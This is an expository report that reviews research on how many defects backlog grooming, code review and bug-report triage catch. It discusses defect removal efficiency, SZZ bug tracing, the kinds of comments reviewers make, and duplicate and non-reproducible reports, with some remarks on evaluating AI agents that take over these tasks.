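Companies would struggle to produce better figures from their own history. When a question at the grooming meeting leads the product owner to add the shop's access rule to the ticket, nobody files a bug, because the code hasn't been written yet. The issue tracker may keep the old version of the text, but the edit looks the same as one that records a detail everyone already knew.

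Some of the most valuable catches leave even less evidence. If someone points out that the customer's accounting software can already import the orders directly, the team may close the ticket without building anything. The record shows only a cancelled request, though the meeting may have saved weeks of work. A code reviewer's comment usually stays attached to the pull request, where a researcher can count it years later.

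Errors that grooming misses are also hard to find, because companies tend to record them as something else. If a customer complains about the missing access rule, the company might log a security bug against the code or a new request to restrict downloads to administrators. Neither entry would show that the fault already existed during grooming.

Without such records, people have often justified requirement reviews by their estimated savings. Porter and colleagues describe Doolan's calculation that each hour spent inspecting requirements at Shell Research saved 30 hours of maintenance. Doolan assumed that every fault the inspectors found would otherwise have reached users. Some probably wouldn't have, since a developer who tries to build from two contradictory notes will often notice the problem and ask. The 30 hours may therefore be a better guide to how much maintenance a fault requires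 once it reaches users than to how many faults the inspections kept from reaching them.

Kantorowitz and colleagues cite textbook examples in which a requirement fault cost 100 to 200 times as much to correct once the program was in use as during requirements analysis. That comparison may be misleading if the faults that survive until then are harder to fix than the ones reviewers catch early. An ambiguous date format and a wrong assumption about how a customer's business works would cost different amounts to correct even at the same stage.

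A company that stops grooming its backlog could build the wrong thing more often with little change in its bug count. These mistakes would show up mostly as change requests, rebuilt features and features that nobody uses, and few companies would trace them back to the questions people stopped asking before work began.

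## Records of defects caught and defects that reached users

Code review leaves more records than grooming does, so a company can use its own history to estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch. Published estimates range from about a third to more than 90 percent, but many trace back to a few old sources that give too little data for anyone to check the figures.

### Calculating defect removal efficiency

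The usual measure is defect removal efficiency, the share of known defects that a company removes before release. The consultant Capers Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, counts the defects found during development, waits 90 days after release, and then adds the ones that customers have reported:

defect removal efficiency = defects removed before release ÷ (defects removed before release + defects reported in the first 90 days)

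If a team removed 90 defects and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90 percent.

The same calculation works for a single review stage if defects that later tests find also count as escapes. Suppose the online shop's reviewers catch 60 defects in a release. Tests then catch 35, and customers report 10 in the first 90 days. Five of the defects caught by tests came from repairs that developers made after the review, so the reviewers could not have seen them. That leaves 30 escapes found by tests and 10 found by customers:

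60 ÷ (60 + 30 + 10) = 60 percent

The company as a whole removed 95 of 105 known defects, or about 90 percent. Using that figure for review alone would greatly overstate the share of defects that reviewers caught.

Even the 60 percent is probably higher than the true catch rate, because it leaves out defects that nobody found within 90 days. If customers report another 20 such defects over the next two years, the figure falls to 50 percent. Jones notes that ISBSG, an industry benchmarking group, stops counting 30 days after release and so gets higher figures than he does. He also lists complications in counting, including invalid reports, defects inherited from earlier releases, and defects that the company's own staff find after release.

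Poor testing makes review look better too. Suppose the tests miss 15 of the 30 defects they caught in the example, and customers report only 5 of those 15 in time to be counted. Review efficiency rises to 67 percent (60 of 90), although the reviewers caught the same defects. A company that gives review and testing to agents at the same time could see its review figure improve because its testing got worse.

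### Where the usual figures come from

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976), the IBM paper that set out the formal inspection process, is the source of the common figure that inspections catch 82 percent of errors. The figure comes from a single program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurance company Aetna. Groups of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. The developers' own testing found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found no more, so the inspections had caught 38 of the 46 errors found per thousand statements.

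The Aetna result combines two inspections, one of which took place before anyone had written the code. Fagan's reference for it is an IBM marketing newsletter. It is also unclear how many of the errors would have affected users. Fagan defines an error as something that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected result, but his sample inspection report lists an introductory comment that "needs expansion" as a minor error. If the Aetna count included entries like that, it mixed functional and evolvability defects.

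Fagan also writes that in one systems programming project, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. That figure excludes errors users found later, and he warns that IBM's operating system results don't represent every situation.

Fagan also used such percentages to estimate how many errors remain. If inspections usually find half of the errors and an inspection finds 10 in a module, about 10 should be left. As he says, this works only if inspections find a fairly constant share of the errors. But individual sessions in Basili and Selby's experiment found anywhere from none to all of a program's faults. If the 10 errors in Fagan's example were only a quarter of the total, 30 would be left.

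Jones gives U.S. averages from a much larger collection, which he says covers more than 13,000 projects. He reports that formal code inspections catch 85 percent of defects on average, with a range of 60 to 96 percent, and that informal peer reviews catch 50 percent, with a range of 35 to 60 percent. The figure for informal reviews is more relevant to pull requests, because most are reviewed without assigned roles or a meeting.

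His average for formal requirement inspections is 78 percent, far above the 20 to 50 percent that teams found in experiments. Part of the gap may come from the denominator, since companies can count only the requirement faults that somebody noticed and recorded as such.

Jones's article doesn't include the project data, so readers can't check how companies counted their defects or which projects supplied each average. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For regression testing, which checks that old features still work, he gives a minimum of 35 percent, an average of 35 percent and a maximum of 45 percent. The average can equal the minimum only if every project had the same result, but then the maximum would also be 35 percent.

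Jones also makes a mistake in his worked example of a project that relies on testing. The program starts with 5,000 defects, the first tests find 1,900, and the repairs introduce 133 new ones. That should leave 3,233, but he gives 2,967 because he subtracted the new defects instead of adding them. With the new defects added at every stage, the project would deliver about 830 defects, not the 613 he reports. The example is hypothetical, so the mistake doesn't show that his averages are wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on them without seeing the data.

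Jones (2012) complains in *Software Quality Metrics* that the industry lacks solid data on finding and fixing bugs, and that many companies start counting only at testing. Those companies would have no record of what their reviewers caught. Yet others repeat his figures as established results. For example, *Inspection catches 70% of defects*, a page from the software quality organisation IfSQ, presents that number as a research finding and lists as its source a two-page article Jones published in 1996.

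The claim that peer reviews catch 60 percent of defects comes from *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), though Boehm had already published the figure in a 1987 column. Boehm and Basili write that "numerous studies" found between 31 and 93 percent, with a median of around 60. They don't cite the studies, so readers can't tell how many examined code and how many examined requirements or designs, or whether the reviews were formal.

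These figures may still be roughly right. Jones's 50 percent for informal reviews is close to what reviewers found in the controlled experiments. But even if his range is accurate, a company can't tell from it whether its own reviewers catch 35 percent of defects or 60. The figures also don't show how many defects each method catches that the others miss. Boehm and Basili themselves ask whether a company that invests in several methods is "paying for the same defects to be removed three times".

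### Unreviewed changes and cursory reviews

More recent studies use public project records, which other researchers can reanalyse. They compare parts of a program to test whether those with weaker review had more defects after release. They don't try to count the defects that reviewers caught.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. For every component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how the number of defects varies with review practice when other measured factors, such as earlier defects, stay the same.

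Researchers estimated that low review coverage, meaning that many changes went in without review, produces components with up to two additional defects, and that low participation, such as authors approving their own changes, produces components with up to five. Both numbers are predictions for a typical component in one release, Qt 5.0.0. The researchers rounded every fraction up, so the "two" could be anything above one and the "five" anything above four. The first estimate applies where less than 6 percent of the changes had a review, and the second where authors alone approved at least 84 percent of the changes.

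In the regressions, review coverage helped explain defects in only two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. Comparing Qt's components directly gives nearly the opposite result. In Qt 5.0.0, 18 percent of fully reviewed components had a post-release defect, compared with 23 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. In Qt 5.1.0, where coverage added nothing to the regression, the shares were 11 percent of fully reviewed components and 35 percent of the others. The apparent effect of coverage seems to depend heavily on which other factors the analysis includes.

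Unreviewed code also tends to differ from reviewed code in other ways. Nine serial-port components were among the worst parts of Qt 5.0.0, and at most 10 percent of their changes had been reviewed. Developers had built much of this code in an incubation area with lax review rules. New, experimental code would probably have had more defects even with careful review.

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, repeated the analysis on smartphone software at Sony Mobile. They found no relation between the earlier measures of coverage and participation and post-release defects, but the three measures they added were all related to those defects.

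Components were less likely to have a defect when Sony's own developers had written a higher share of their changes. That share is partly a measure of review coverage, because Sony's engineers didn't individually review the changes that came in with outside code such as Android. But an engineer told the researchers that internal code is easier to work with because the people who wrote it are there to answer questions, which would help with or without review.

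The other two were about participation. Components had more defects when authors were the only people to test their own changes, and fewer when authors revised their changes more during review. Adding these two measures barely improved the model's ability to tell defective components from clean ones, which rose from 0.669 to 0.674 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The length of review discussions made no difference at Sony, whereas McIntosh and colleagues had found more defects in components where more changes went in without discussion. Sony's engineers suggested this was because they often discuss code in person, and the review tool records only what people type. A company that judges its reviewers by their written comments could also miss these conversations, and an agent that writes a long comment on every change would look far more thorough than the reviewers.

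Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser. Their regression explained 62 percent of the variation in defects in Qt 5.0 with the review measures and 61 percent without them. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66 and 64 percent. Discussion length was among the more influential measures in Qt but made no significant difference in Chrome. When the researchers discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he did not believe review measures could dominate traditional ones such as size and earlier defects.

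They also used a Bayesian network, a model of how all the measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and post-release defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files with many past defects, and those files went on to have more.

This is good evidence that the earlier results are fragile, but weak evidence that review makes no difference. If a component's reviewers are careless and let many defects through two years in a row, the first year's defects will predict the second year's about as well as any measure of review does. Removing the review measures from the regression would then barely change its fit, even though careless review was responsible for the defects in both years.

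### Who does the reviewing

*Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. It included only modules where every change had been reviewed, so differences in review coverage could not affect the result. Modules were more likely to have a defect in the two months after release when a larger share of their contributors had each done no more than 5 percent of the module's writing and no more than 5 percent of its reviewing. The relation was significant in five of the six releases.

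Counting reviews as experience seems sensible, since at least two-thirds of a module's contributors had only reviewed its code. But the result may partly reflect how many people work on a module. At most 19 people can each do over 5 percent of the writing, and the same limit applies to reviewing, so a module with dozens of contributors will usually have many minor ones, however skilled they are. The researchers left the number of contributors out of the regression because it correlated too closely with the share of minor contributors.

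In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied individual Mozilla reviews from 2013. Reviewers were more likely to approve a change that introduced a bug if they had longer queues, and less likely if they had completed more reviews. They also missed more bugs in larger changes. The researchers fitted separate regressions for personal factors, such as queue length, and for participation, and each included technical factors, such as the size of the change. Each regression explained only about 12 to 17 percent of the variation, so most of the difference between good and bad reviews remained unexplained.

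### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Kononenko and colleagues are better known for a different number. They found that 15,188 of 28,127 reviews, or 54 percent, had approved a change that introduced a bug. To get this figure, they had to trace each bug back to the change it came from, and they used a method called SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It has four steps:

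1. Find a change that fixed a bug, usually from the bug number in its description.
2. Compare the code before and after the fix, and list the old lines that the fix removed or altered.
3. Look up the most recent earlier change to each of those lines in the project's history.
4. Discard any change that entered the code after someone had reported the bug. The rest count as the changes that introduced it.

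The second step causes some false matches, because a fix may also tidy up lines unrelated to the bug. Kononenko and colleagues checked the results for 100 randomly chosen changes and found that 39 of the 429 candidates, or 9 percent, involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. This figure leaves out other kinds of error. For example, if a developer had renamed a variable on a line that was already faulty, SZZ would wrongly identify the renaming as the source of the bug.

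A larger problem may be that Mozilla's issue tracker holds feature requests as well as bugs. The researchers couldn't separate the two, so they treated every change as a bug fix. Suppose the shop's spreadsheet works correctly and a developer later edits one line to add a tax column. SZZ would record that the original change introduced a bug and that its reviewer missed it. This could inflate the 54 percent considerably. Earlier studies that Kononenko and colleagues cite found 42 and 30 percent for Mozilla, but they covered older periods.

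SZZ also misses many real escapes. It ignores lines that a fix adds, so it can't trace a bug that developers repair only by adding code. The shop's unguarded download is an example, since the fix would probably be a new check on who is requesting the file. SZZ is therefore weakest on bugs caused by missing code, and some benchmarks that test AI reviewers on past bugs share this weakness because they use SZZ to choose their cases.

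Even a correct SZZ match identifies only a code change, not the handoff that should have caught the problem. If a bug began as a mistake in the ticket, SZZ would still count it as one that code review missed.

### Why these results do not give a catch rate

SZZ finds only bugs that got through review, because a bug that a reviewer caught never needed a later fix. The 54 percent would therefore not be a catch rate even if every match were correct. Suppose 54 of 100 reviews each missed one bug. The reviewers' catch rate would be 74 percent if they caught 150 other bugs, but 10 percent if they caught 6. The regressions have the same limitation, because they count only defects found after release.

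Comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes does not by itself show what share of defects review catches, because a change counts as faulty whether it has one defect or several. Shimagaki and colleagues cite a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed code is twice as likely to introduce defects. If every change had four defects, reviewers would have to catch about 84 percent of them to halve the share of faulty changes. With an even chance of catching each defect, they would still leave at least one in 94 percent of the changes they reviewed.

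The comparison also assumes that reviewed and unreviewed changes were equally risky. Teams may skip review for trivial changes, which makes review look useless, or for rushed ones, which makes it look better than it is. Differences in risk can even make careful review look harmful. In two of the four Mozilla datasets, changes with more reviewer comments were more likely to introduce bugs, probably because reviewers comment more on changes that worry them.

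If a company assigned changes to review at random, as the Lucent experiment did with its inspection teams, the reviewed and unreviewed changes would be comparable. The company could then estimate how many defects the review step keeps from users, but not how many the reviewers catch, because programmers catch some themselves. Many changes at Sony Mobile went through several revisions before any reviewer had commented, and two engineers explained that they notice easy mistakes when they see their own code in the review tool. A company could lose this benefit if an agent writes the code and nobody rereads it before review.

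## What kinds of problems reviewers' comments raise

Roughly three-quarters of the problems that code reviewers raise are evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change, and about a quarter are functional defects. Studies of companies, students and open-source projects all found similar ratios, although they counted different things.

### Problems raised in review meetings

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by groups of students. At the company, up to four reviewers read the new code on their own and then met to discuss it while a researcher took notes. The company's reviewers raised 388 defects and the students raised 371. A defect was anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality.

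About 75 percent of these defects did not affect the software's visible behaviour. The totals include some false alarms. Without them, evolvability defects made up 77 percent at the company and 85 percent among the students. The students' share may be higher partly because their grades depended on the defects they reported, which gave them a reason to list small ones.

The researchers divided the defects into these classes:

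| Kind | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolvability | Documentation | A variable's name doesn't explain its purpose |
| Evolvability | Visual representation | Wrong indentation makes the code hard to read |
| Evolvability | Structure: organisation | A function is in the wrong module |
| Evolvability | Structure: solution approach | The author wrote a function that the system already provides |
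| Functional | Resource | The program never releases memory it has reserved |
| Functional | Check | The code doesn't check whether a function returned an invalid value |
| Functional | Interface | The code calls another part of the system with the wrong parameter |
| Functional | Logic | A condition compares the wrong values |
| Functional | Timing | Two processes change the same data at once |
| Functional | Support | The build uses the wrong version of an external library |
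| Functional | Larger defects | A feature is incomplete and fails in some situations |

Neither group found any timing or support defects. Visual representation accounted for only about a tenth of the evolvability defects, while more than half of those at the company were structural. Some structural defects, such as two blocks of code that look different but do the same job, are hard to spot without knowing the system well.

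The share of functional defects among those reviewers find depends on how thoroughly authors test their code before review. Both groups had done some testing, so reviewers could find only the bugs that those tests had missed. In another study, where the code had passed only minimal tests, a larger share of the defects reviewers found were functional, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think the lighter testing probably explains the difference. If a company's coding agents start testing their work more thoroughly, reviewers' comments will probably shift towards maintainability, even if the reviewers are as good at finding bugs as before.

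Ordinary tests can't detect evolvability defects, so later testing won't catch any that review misses. These defects slow down whoever has to change the code later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that compared two systems with the same functions. Adding a feature took 28 percent longer in the system with the poorer structure, and fixing errors took 36 percent longer. It is less clear how much such defects would slow down an agent. Bad indentation may make little difference, but an agent correcting a calculation that appears in two places still has to find both.

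### Changes that authors make during review

Reviewers can point out a problem in a comment without anyone fixing it. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014) therefore classifies more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code during review. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues considered over 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules.

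Evolvability changes made up about 81 percent of all changes in a random sample of ConQAT tasks, 75 percent in its most recent tasks and 69 percent in GROMACS. Although these figures are similar, they are less reliable than they look because a few large tasks dominate each sample. One task accounted for 93 of the 216 changes in GROMACS, so a different sample could easily have given a different percentage.

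Teams also rejected 7 to 9 percent of review comments in ConQAT and 35 percent in GROMACS. A company that tests an agent against its reviewers' past comments without removing the rejected ones will penalise the agent for not repeating them.

But comments don't record everything that review achieves. Between 10 and 22 percent of the changes did not follow from any written comment, and ConQAT's developers said that almost all of those in their project were the author's own idea. Authors made such changes only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something. The request may have prompted them to reread their code. A simpler explanation is that authors have no further chance to change code that a reviewer approves immediately.

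### What Microsoft's developers expected and found useful

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft code reviews. Only 14 percent were about defects, while 29 percent were about improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, and only five concerned security. In the paper's survey, however, 44 percent of programmers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, and 39 percent named improving the code in other ways.

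The 14 percent may be low partly because of how the researchers chose the comments. They sampled 200 discussion threads with at least two comments each and counted every comment, including replies from the code's authors. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the code's author fixed it without answering, that comment could not be in the sample. A long exchange about why the author had made a change would add several comments to the total.

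Developers said finding defects requires a better understanding of the change than any other goal of review. Some complained that colleagues looked only for easy errors, and 82 percent said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they typically described as deeper. A small number of comments about bugs may therefore mean the reviewers didn't know the code well, not that it had few bugs.

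Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, asked seven Microsoft developers to classify and rate 145 comments on their own recent changes. The developers rated almost 69 percent at least somewhat useful. They rated most comments about functional defects useful. Comments about documentation, layout and structure made up more than 60 percent of those rated "somewhat useful". The comments rated not useful were mostly false alarms, praise, and questions reviewers asked to understand the code.

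The researchers then built a program to classify about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, and it labelled 65.5 percent of them useful. Its most important signal was whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment. By this measure, a comment that leads the author to delete a space is as useful as one that prevents data loss, so an agent could score well without finding any bugs.

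The measure may also undervalue questions. If a reviewer asks who should be able to download the online shop's orders, the answer could reveal the missing access rule. But the author might add the rule in another file, which would make the program less likely to label the question useful.

About a third of the comments from reviewers new to a file were useful, compared with about two-thirds from those who had reviewed it before. Newcomers probably ask more questions, which lowers their share of useful comments, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they miss twice as many defects.

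### The claim that code reviews do not find bugs

Czerwonka and colleagues claim that code reviews do not find bugs, on the grounds that only about 15 percent of comments indicate a possible defect. They add that at least half of comments concern long-term maintainability, but their two-page paper doesn't explain how they obtained either figure. In slides from a talk, *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering*, Czerwonka credits both figures to the comment classification by Bosu and colleagues.

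If the 15 percent is a share of the 145 comments from the interviews, it represents about 22 comments. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 22 percent. That range may be too narrow, because all the comments were on changes by the same seven authors.

The figure is also less unusual than it looks. The total includes questions, praise and other comments that don't report a defect of either kind. If 15 percent of comments are about functional defects and 50 percent are about maintainability, functional defects make up 23 percent of the two groups combined. That is the same share as at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied. The categories in these studies don't match exactly, but a rough comparison is possible:

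| Study | What the researchers counted | Functional share of functional and evolvability items |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Defects raised in review | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Defects raised in review | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Code changes made during review | 19–31% |
| *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* | Comments in discussion threads | 32% |
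| Czerwonka and colleagues | Review comments | At most 23% |

The reply on Entropic Thoughts is right that the 15 percent is not a catch rate, but its own evidence is also hard to interpret. It cites a book for the claim that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing each day. At that rate, someone who reviewed for an hour every working day would find 30 defects a week. That seems far too many if they are all bugs, but more plausible if most are misleading names and duplicated code.

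The Microsoft paper's argument is also narrower than its title. Czerwonka and colleagues write that reviews "often do not find functionality defects that should block a code submission", and they are concerned about the time reviews take. They report that developers spend an average of six hours a week on reviews and that the median change waits about 24 hours for approval. They conclude that companies should use review more selectively. A low share of comments about bugs may support this conclusion if a company reviews code only to find bugs. If it also wants maintainable code, the other comments are a benefit too.

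### Problems that static analysis could find

Some of these comments don't require a person or an AI agent, because static analysis tools can find the same problems by checking code against fixed rules, usually without running it. In *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, Mehrpour and LaToza (2023) examined 1,323 review comments from about 400 open-source projects. For each comment, they wrote down a rule that the code had broken and judged what kind of tool might be able to check it. For example, one reviewer asked a developer to move a function to another file. The researchers turned this into a rule that a function belongs with the project's utilities if it uses only its own inputs and other utility functions.

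They concluded that tools could in principle detect 76 percent of the problems. Style checkers, which cover things like spacing and naming conventions, might find about 26 percent, and tools that search for patterns in the code's structure might find another 26 percent. Detecting these problems is probably the easiest part of review to automate, and some teams have already done so. In ConQAT, reviews led to few layout changes because the developers' editor formatted the code automatically.

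But the 76 percent is an upper limit, and today's tools are far below it. Mehrpour and LaToza cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which PMD, a widely used tool, could identify 16 percent of the problems found in review. Additional rules could have covered another 17 percent.

The true limit may be lower, partly because Mehrpour and LaToza wrote each rule after reading the reviewer's comment. A tool might catch the next function placed in the wrong file, but a person had to notice the first one before anyone thought of the rule. The study did not test how many false alarms such rules would produce. The researchers also excluded 1,020 of the 2,343 comments they collected. Some were empty or came from bots, but others gave too little context or explanation for the researchers to understand them. The problems those comments raised may also be hard to express as rules.

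The remaining 24 percent of problems required human judgement or information that a traditional tool can't get from the code's syntax and behaviour. About half of these were maintainability problems, such as a name that misrepresented what a value was for. Another 28 percent were implementation errors. In one case, a reviewer thought the program should record an event at a different level of importance because of what the event meant to users.

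Only about a tenth of this remainder, or 2 percent of all the comments, concerned requirements. The shop's missing access rule would probably belong in this group. Perhaps reviewers rarely raise such problems because few remain by that stage, or because the code gives them little reason to ask.

### What a test on bugs alone leaves out

A company that scores an agent only on bugs doesn't test it on most of the problems reviewers raise. Suppose its reviewers caught 23 functional and 77 evolvability defects, and an agent finds 20 of the functional defects and 10 of the evolvability defects. The agent's retention rate is 87 percent for bugs but 30 percent overall. The company might see no rise in customer complaints for months while its code gets steadily harder to change.

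Counting every defect equally creates the opposite problem. An agent that finds 70 of the evolvability defects and none of the bugs has a retention rate of 70 percent, but it would be a poor replacement for the reviewers.

Even if the company scores the two kinds separately, the evolvability score can be misleading if a formatter or style checker would find most of the defects. The company could run those tools first and test the agent on the defects that remain, such as duplicated logic or a function in the wrong module. How much the result matters depends on the software. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that looking for evolvability defects makes little sense if nobody will modify the code again, but that leaving them unfixed is likely to be expensive in a product that people will develop for years.

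## What issue-tracker records show about ticket triage

Triagers reject many of the tickets they read, and issue trackers record each decision. Those records rarely show whether the decision was right, so counting rejected tickets is much easier than counting the errors triage catches. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports in large open-source projects.

### Five decisions about a bug report

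A triager makes up to five decisions about a report, and each one prevents a different error:

| Decision | What can happen if nobody makes it |
|---|---|
| Is it a real fault? | A developer changes code that was correct |
| Is it new? | Two developers fix the same fault |
| Can anyone reproduce it? | A developer spends days on a problem that exists only on the reporter's computer |
| How urgent is it? | A serious fault waits behind trivial ones |
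| Whose is it? | The report sits with a team that can't fix it |

Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) give written criteria for most of these decisions in *TianoForge*. They built an automated triage system for TianoCore, an open-source firmware project. The system treats a report as invalid if it is spam, a question about usage, a description of something that works as designed, or too vague to investigate. It treats two reports as duplicates only if they have the same root cause in the same component. It gives high priority to problems such as crashes, corrupted data and builds that fail for everyone.

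Accepting an invalid report can break working software as well as waste someone's time. For example, a customer of the online shop might report that cancelled orders are missing from the spreadsheet, when the team left them out at another customer's request. If the triager accepts the report as a bug, a developer may put them back and break the feature for that other customer.

### Reports that do not describe a bug

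*Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found about 22 percent of 121,855 bug reports for Eclipse, a widely used set of programming tools, were invalid. It also cites a study by Su and colleagues in which 45 percent of invalid reports described software that was working as designed.

For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller re-read 7,401 issue reports from five open-source Java projects. They used the discussion, and the code change if necessary, to work out what kind of work each report had led to. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8 percent turned out to be something else: 9.0 percent were improvements, 5.1 percent documentation problems, 3.9 percent new features, 2.8 percent reorganisations of the code and 13.0 percent other tasks.

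The researchers included only reports that the projects had marked as fixed, so somebody had already decided that each one deserved some work. That decision may well have been right even when the label was wrong, so the share of mislabeled reports is not the share that triagers should have rejected. Some labels also count as wrong only under a strict definition of a bug. One report warned that large database queries could use too much memory. The researchers classed it as an improvement because the program contained no defect, though a user whose server ran out of memory would probably call it a bug.

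Later papers sometimes repeat the figure imprecisely. Gön and colleagues write that over 33 percent of reported bugs are misclassified feature requests or documentation issues, but those two categories make up only 9 percent in the original table.

Most of the mislabelled reports were filed as bugs but were something else. Fewer than 3 percent of the reports filed as feature requests or improvements were really bugs. This suggests that few bugs go unnoticed among the feature requests, although the sample included only issues that had been fixed, so it would have missed any bugs still waiting there.

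Even careful readers disagree about what counts as a bug. One researcher classified every report, and a second independently checked the 3,093 that the first considered mislabelled. They disagreed on 340, or 11 percent (the paper reports 94 percent agreement, but its counts give 89). A triager has to decide before the discussion and the fix exist, so disagreement is probably more common in daily work.

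### Duplicates and the information they contain

Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013) found that an average of 28 percent of bug reports across nine projects were duplicates. The email program Thunderbird had the highest share, at 49 percent. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show how common duplicates can be. The web server Tomcat had only 8 percent, perhaps because its users are mostly skilled developers. One private company had 22 percent, although its testers spent 20 to 30 minutes searching for earlier reports before filing a new one.

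Some duplicates are very hard to recognise. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) cites research in which Rakha and colleagues found duplicates that took thousands of days to identify, with up to 230 comments and 75 people involved. These are extreme cases, but they show why a tracker's duplicate count is probably too low, since it leaves out every pair that nobody has connected yet.

Correctly closing a duplicate bug report can still lose useful information. Projects typically keep one main report and discard the information in the others. Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008), in *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, studied 16,511 main reports from Eclipse and their 27,838 duplicates. The main reports had an average of 0.24 distinct stack traces (lists of the functions that were running when a program failed), and adding the duplicates raised this to 0.53. The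 average number of operating systems per fault rose from 1 to 1.63. A report from a second operating system could correct the kind of misleading label that Mozilla's triage guide warns about.

Bettenburg and colleagues showed that duplicate bug reports contain new information, but they didn't measure whether it would have helped anyone fix a bug faster. Their survey offers some evidence that it would, since developers said the extra details help and few considered duplicates a serious problem. If a company scores an agent only on how many duplicates it closes, the agent's score won't drop when it discards the one stack trace that explains the fault.

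### Reports that nobody can reproduce

Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, examined 188,319 reports from five open-source projects and a company that makes mobile apps. After excluding duplicates and invalid reports, they found that developers had marked 17 percent of the rest as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4 percent at the company to 28 percent in Firefox.

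The researchers read 1,643 of these reports to find out why nobody could reproduce the problems. In 45 percent of cases, another fix had apparently already removed the fault. Another 24 percent resulted from differences between the reporter's setup and the developer's, 14 percent gave too little information, and 12 percent came from misunderstanding what the software should do. The company supplied 643 of the reports, so these percentages reflect its habits more than any other project's.

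Nearly half of the reports were therefore probably correct when users wrote them but no longer needed a fix. Closing them still prevents an error, because a developer who looks for the fault may change code that now works. Coding agents often did this when Gloaguen and colleagues gave them bugs that someone had already fixed.

Developers also close real bugs by mistake. About 3 percent of the non-reproducible reports were later marked as fixed, and about two-thirds of those the researchers checked had led to a code change. At that rate, roughly 2 percent of all non-reproducible reports led to one.

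The share of non-reproducible reports later marked as fixed includes only mistakes that somebody went back and corrected, so it shouldn't be treated as the error rate. Firefox's tracker automatically closed old reports that no second user had confirmed, with a message explaining that such reports rarely lead to a fix. Closing them makes a fix even less likely. At the app company, 17 percent of non-reproducible reports were later marked as fixed, compared with 1 percent in Firefox. The company's developers may have made more mistakes, or they may have been more willing to look at reports again.

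One mistaken closure can matter more than hundreds of correct ones. Joorabchi and colleagues describe a report to Facebook about a flaw that let anyone post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem, and took no action. The person who found the flaw later exposed it.

Reopened reports make the records even harder to interpret. Developers marked one report as fixed, reopened it, marked it as fixed again, and later marked it as invalid and then non-reproducible before finally fixing it. A researcher who downloaded the data while the report was marked as invalid or non-reproducible would have counted a real bug as a correct rejection.

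### Reports that move between people

*Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) examines how often developers reassign bug reports. Among reports that developers had assigned and verified, 44 percent in Eclipse and 37 percent in Mozilla were reassigned at least once. A reassignment took about 50 days on average.

Not all of these reassignments were triage errors. When the researchers showed their results to Eclipse's developers, Martin Oberhuber replied in *Bug Tossing Graphs* (2009), a project mailing-list thread, that some of the people in the charts had retired. Many of the reassignments might have been those people giving up all their bugs on the same day.

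At Microsoft, reassignment was often part of the diagnosis. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) found in *Not My Bug!* that a typical Windows Vista bug report was reassigned twice. When they asked employees why reports were reassigned, the most common of the 358 answers was that people were looking for the root cause. For example, if a program crashes when someone clicks a button, the report usually goes to the team that made the button, which may find that the fault is in a lower layer of the system and pass the report on. Other reassignments wasted time, including what employees called "bug pong" between teams that each thought the other was responsible.

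Fewer handoffs therefore don't necessarily mean that an agent is better at triage. The agent could send the crash to the button's team, which might hide the symptom and close the report while the lower layer keeps failing elsewhere.

There is less evidence about how well triagers judge urgency. Jeong and colleagues found that the first action on a report came after an average of 17 days in Eclipse and 26 in Mozilla, but after only 5 and 7 days for reports that developers later verified. Triagers may have recognised the real faults sooner, or clear reports may be easier both to act on and to verify. These averages don't show how long the few urgent reports waited.

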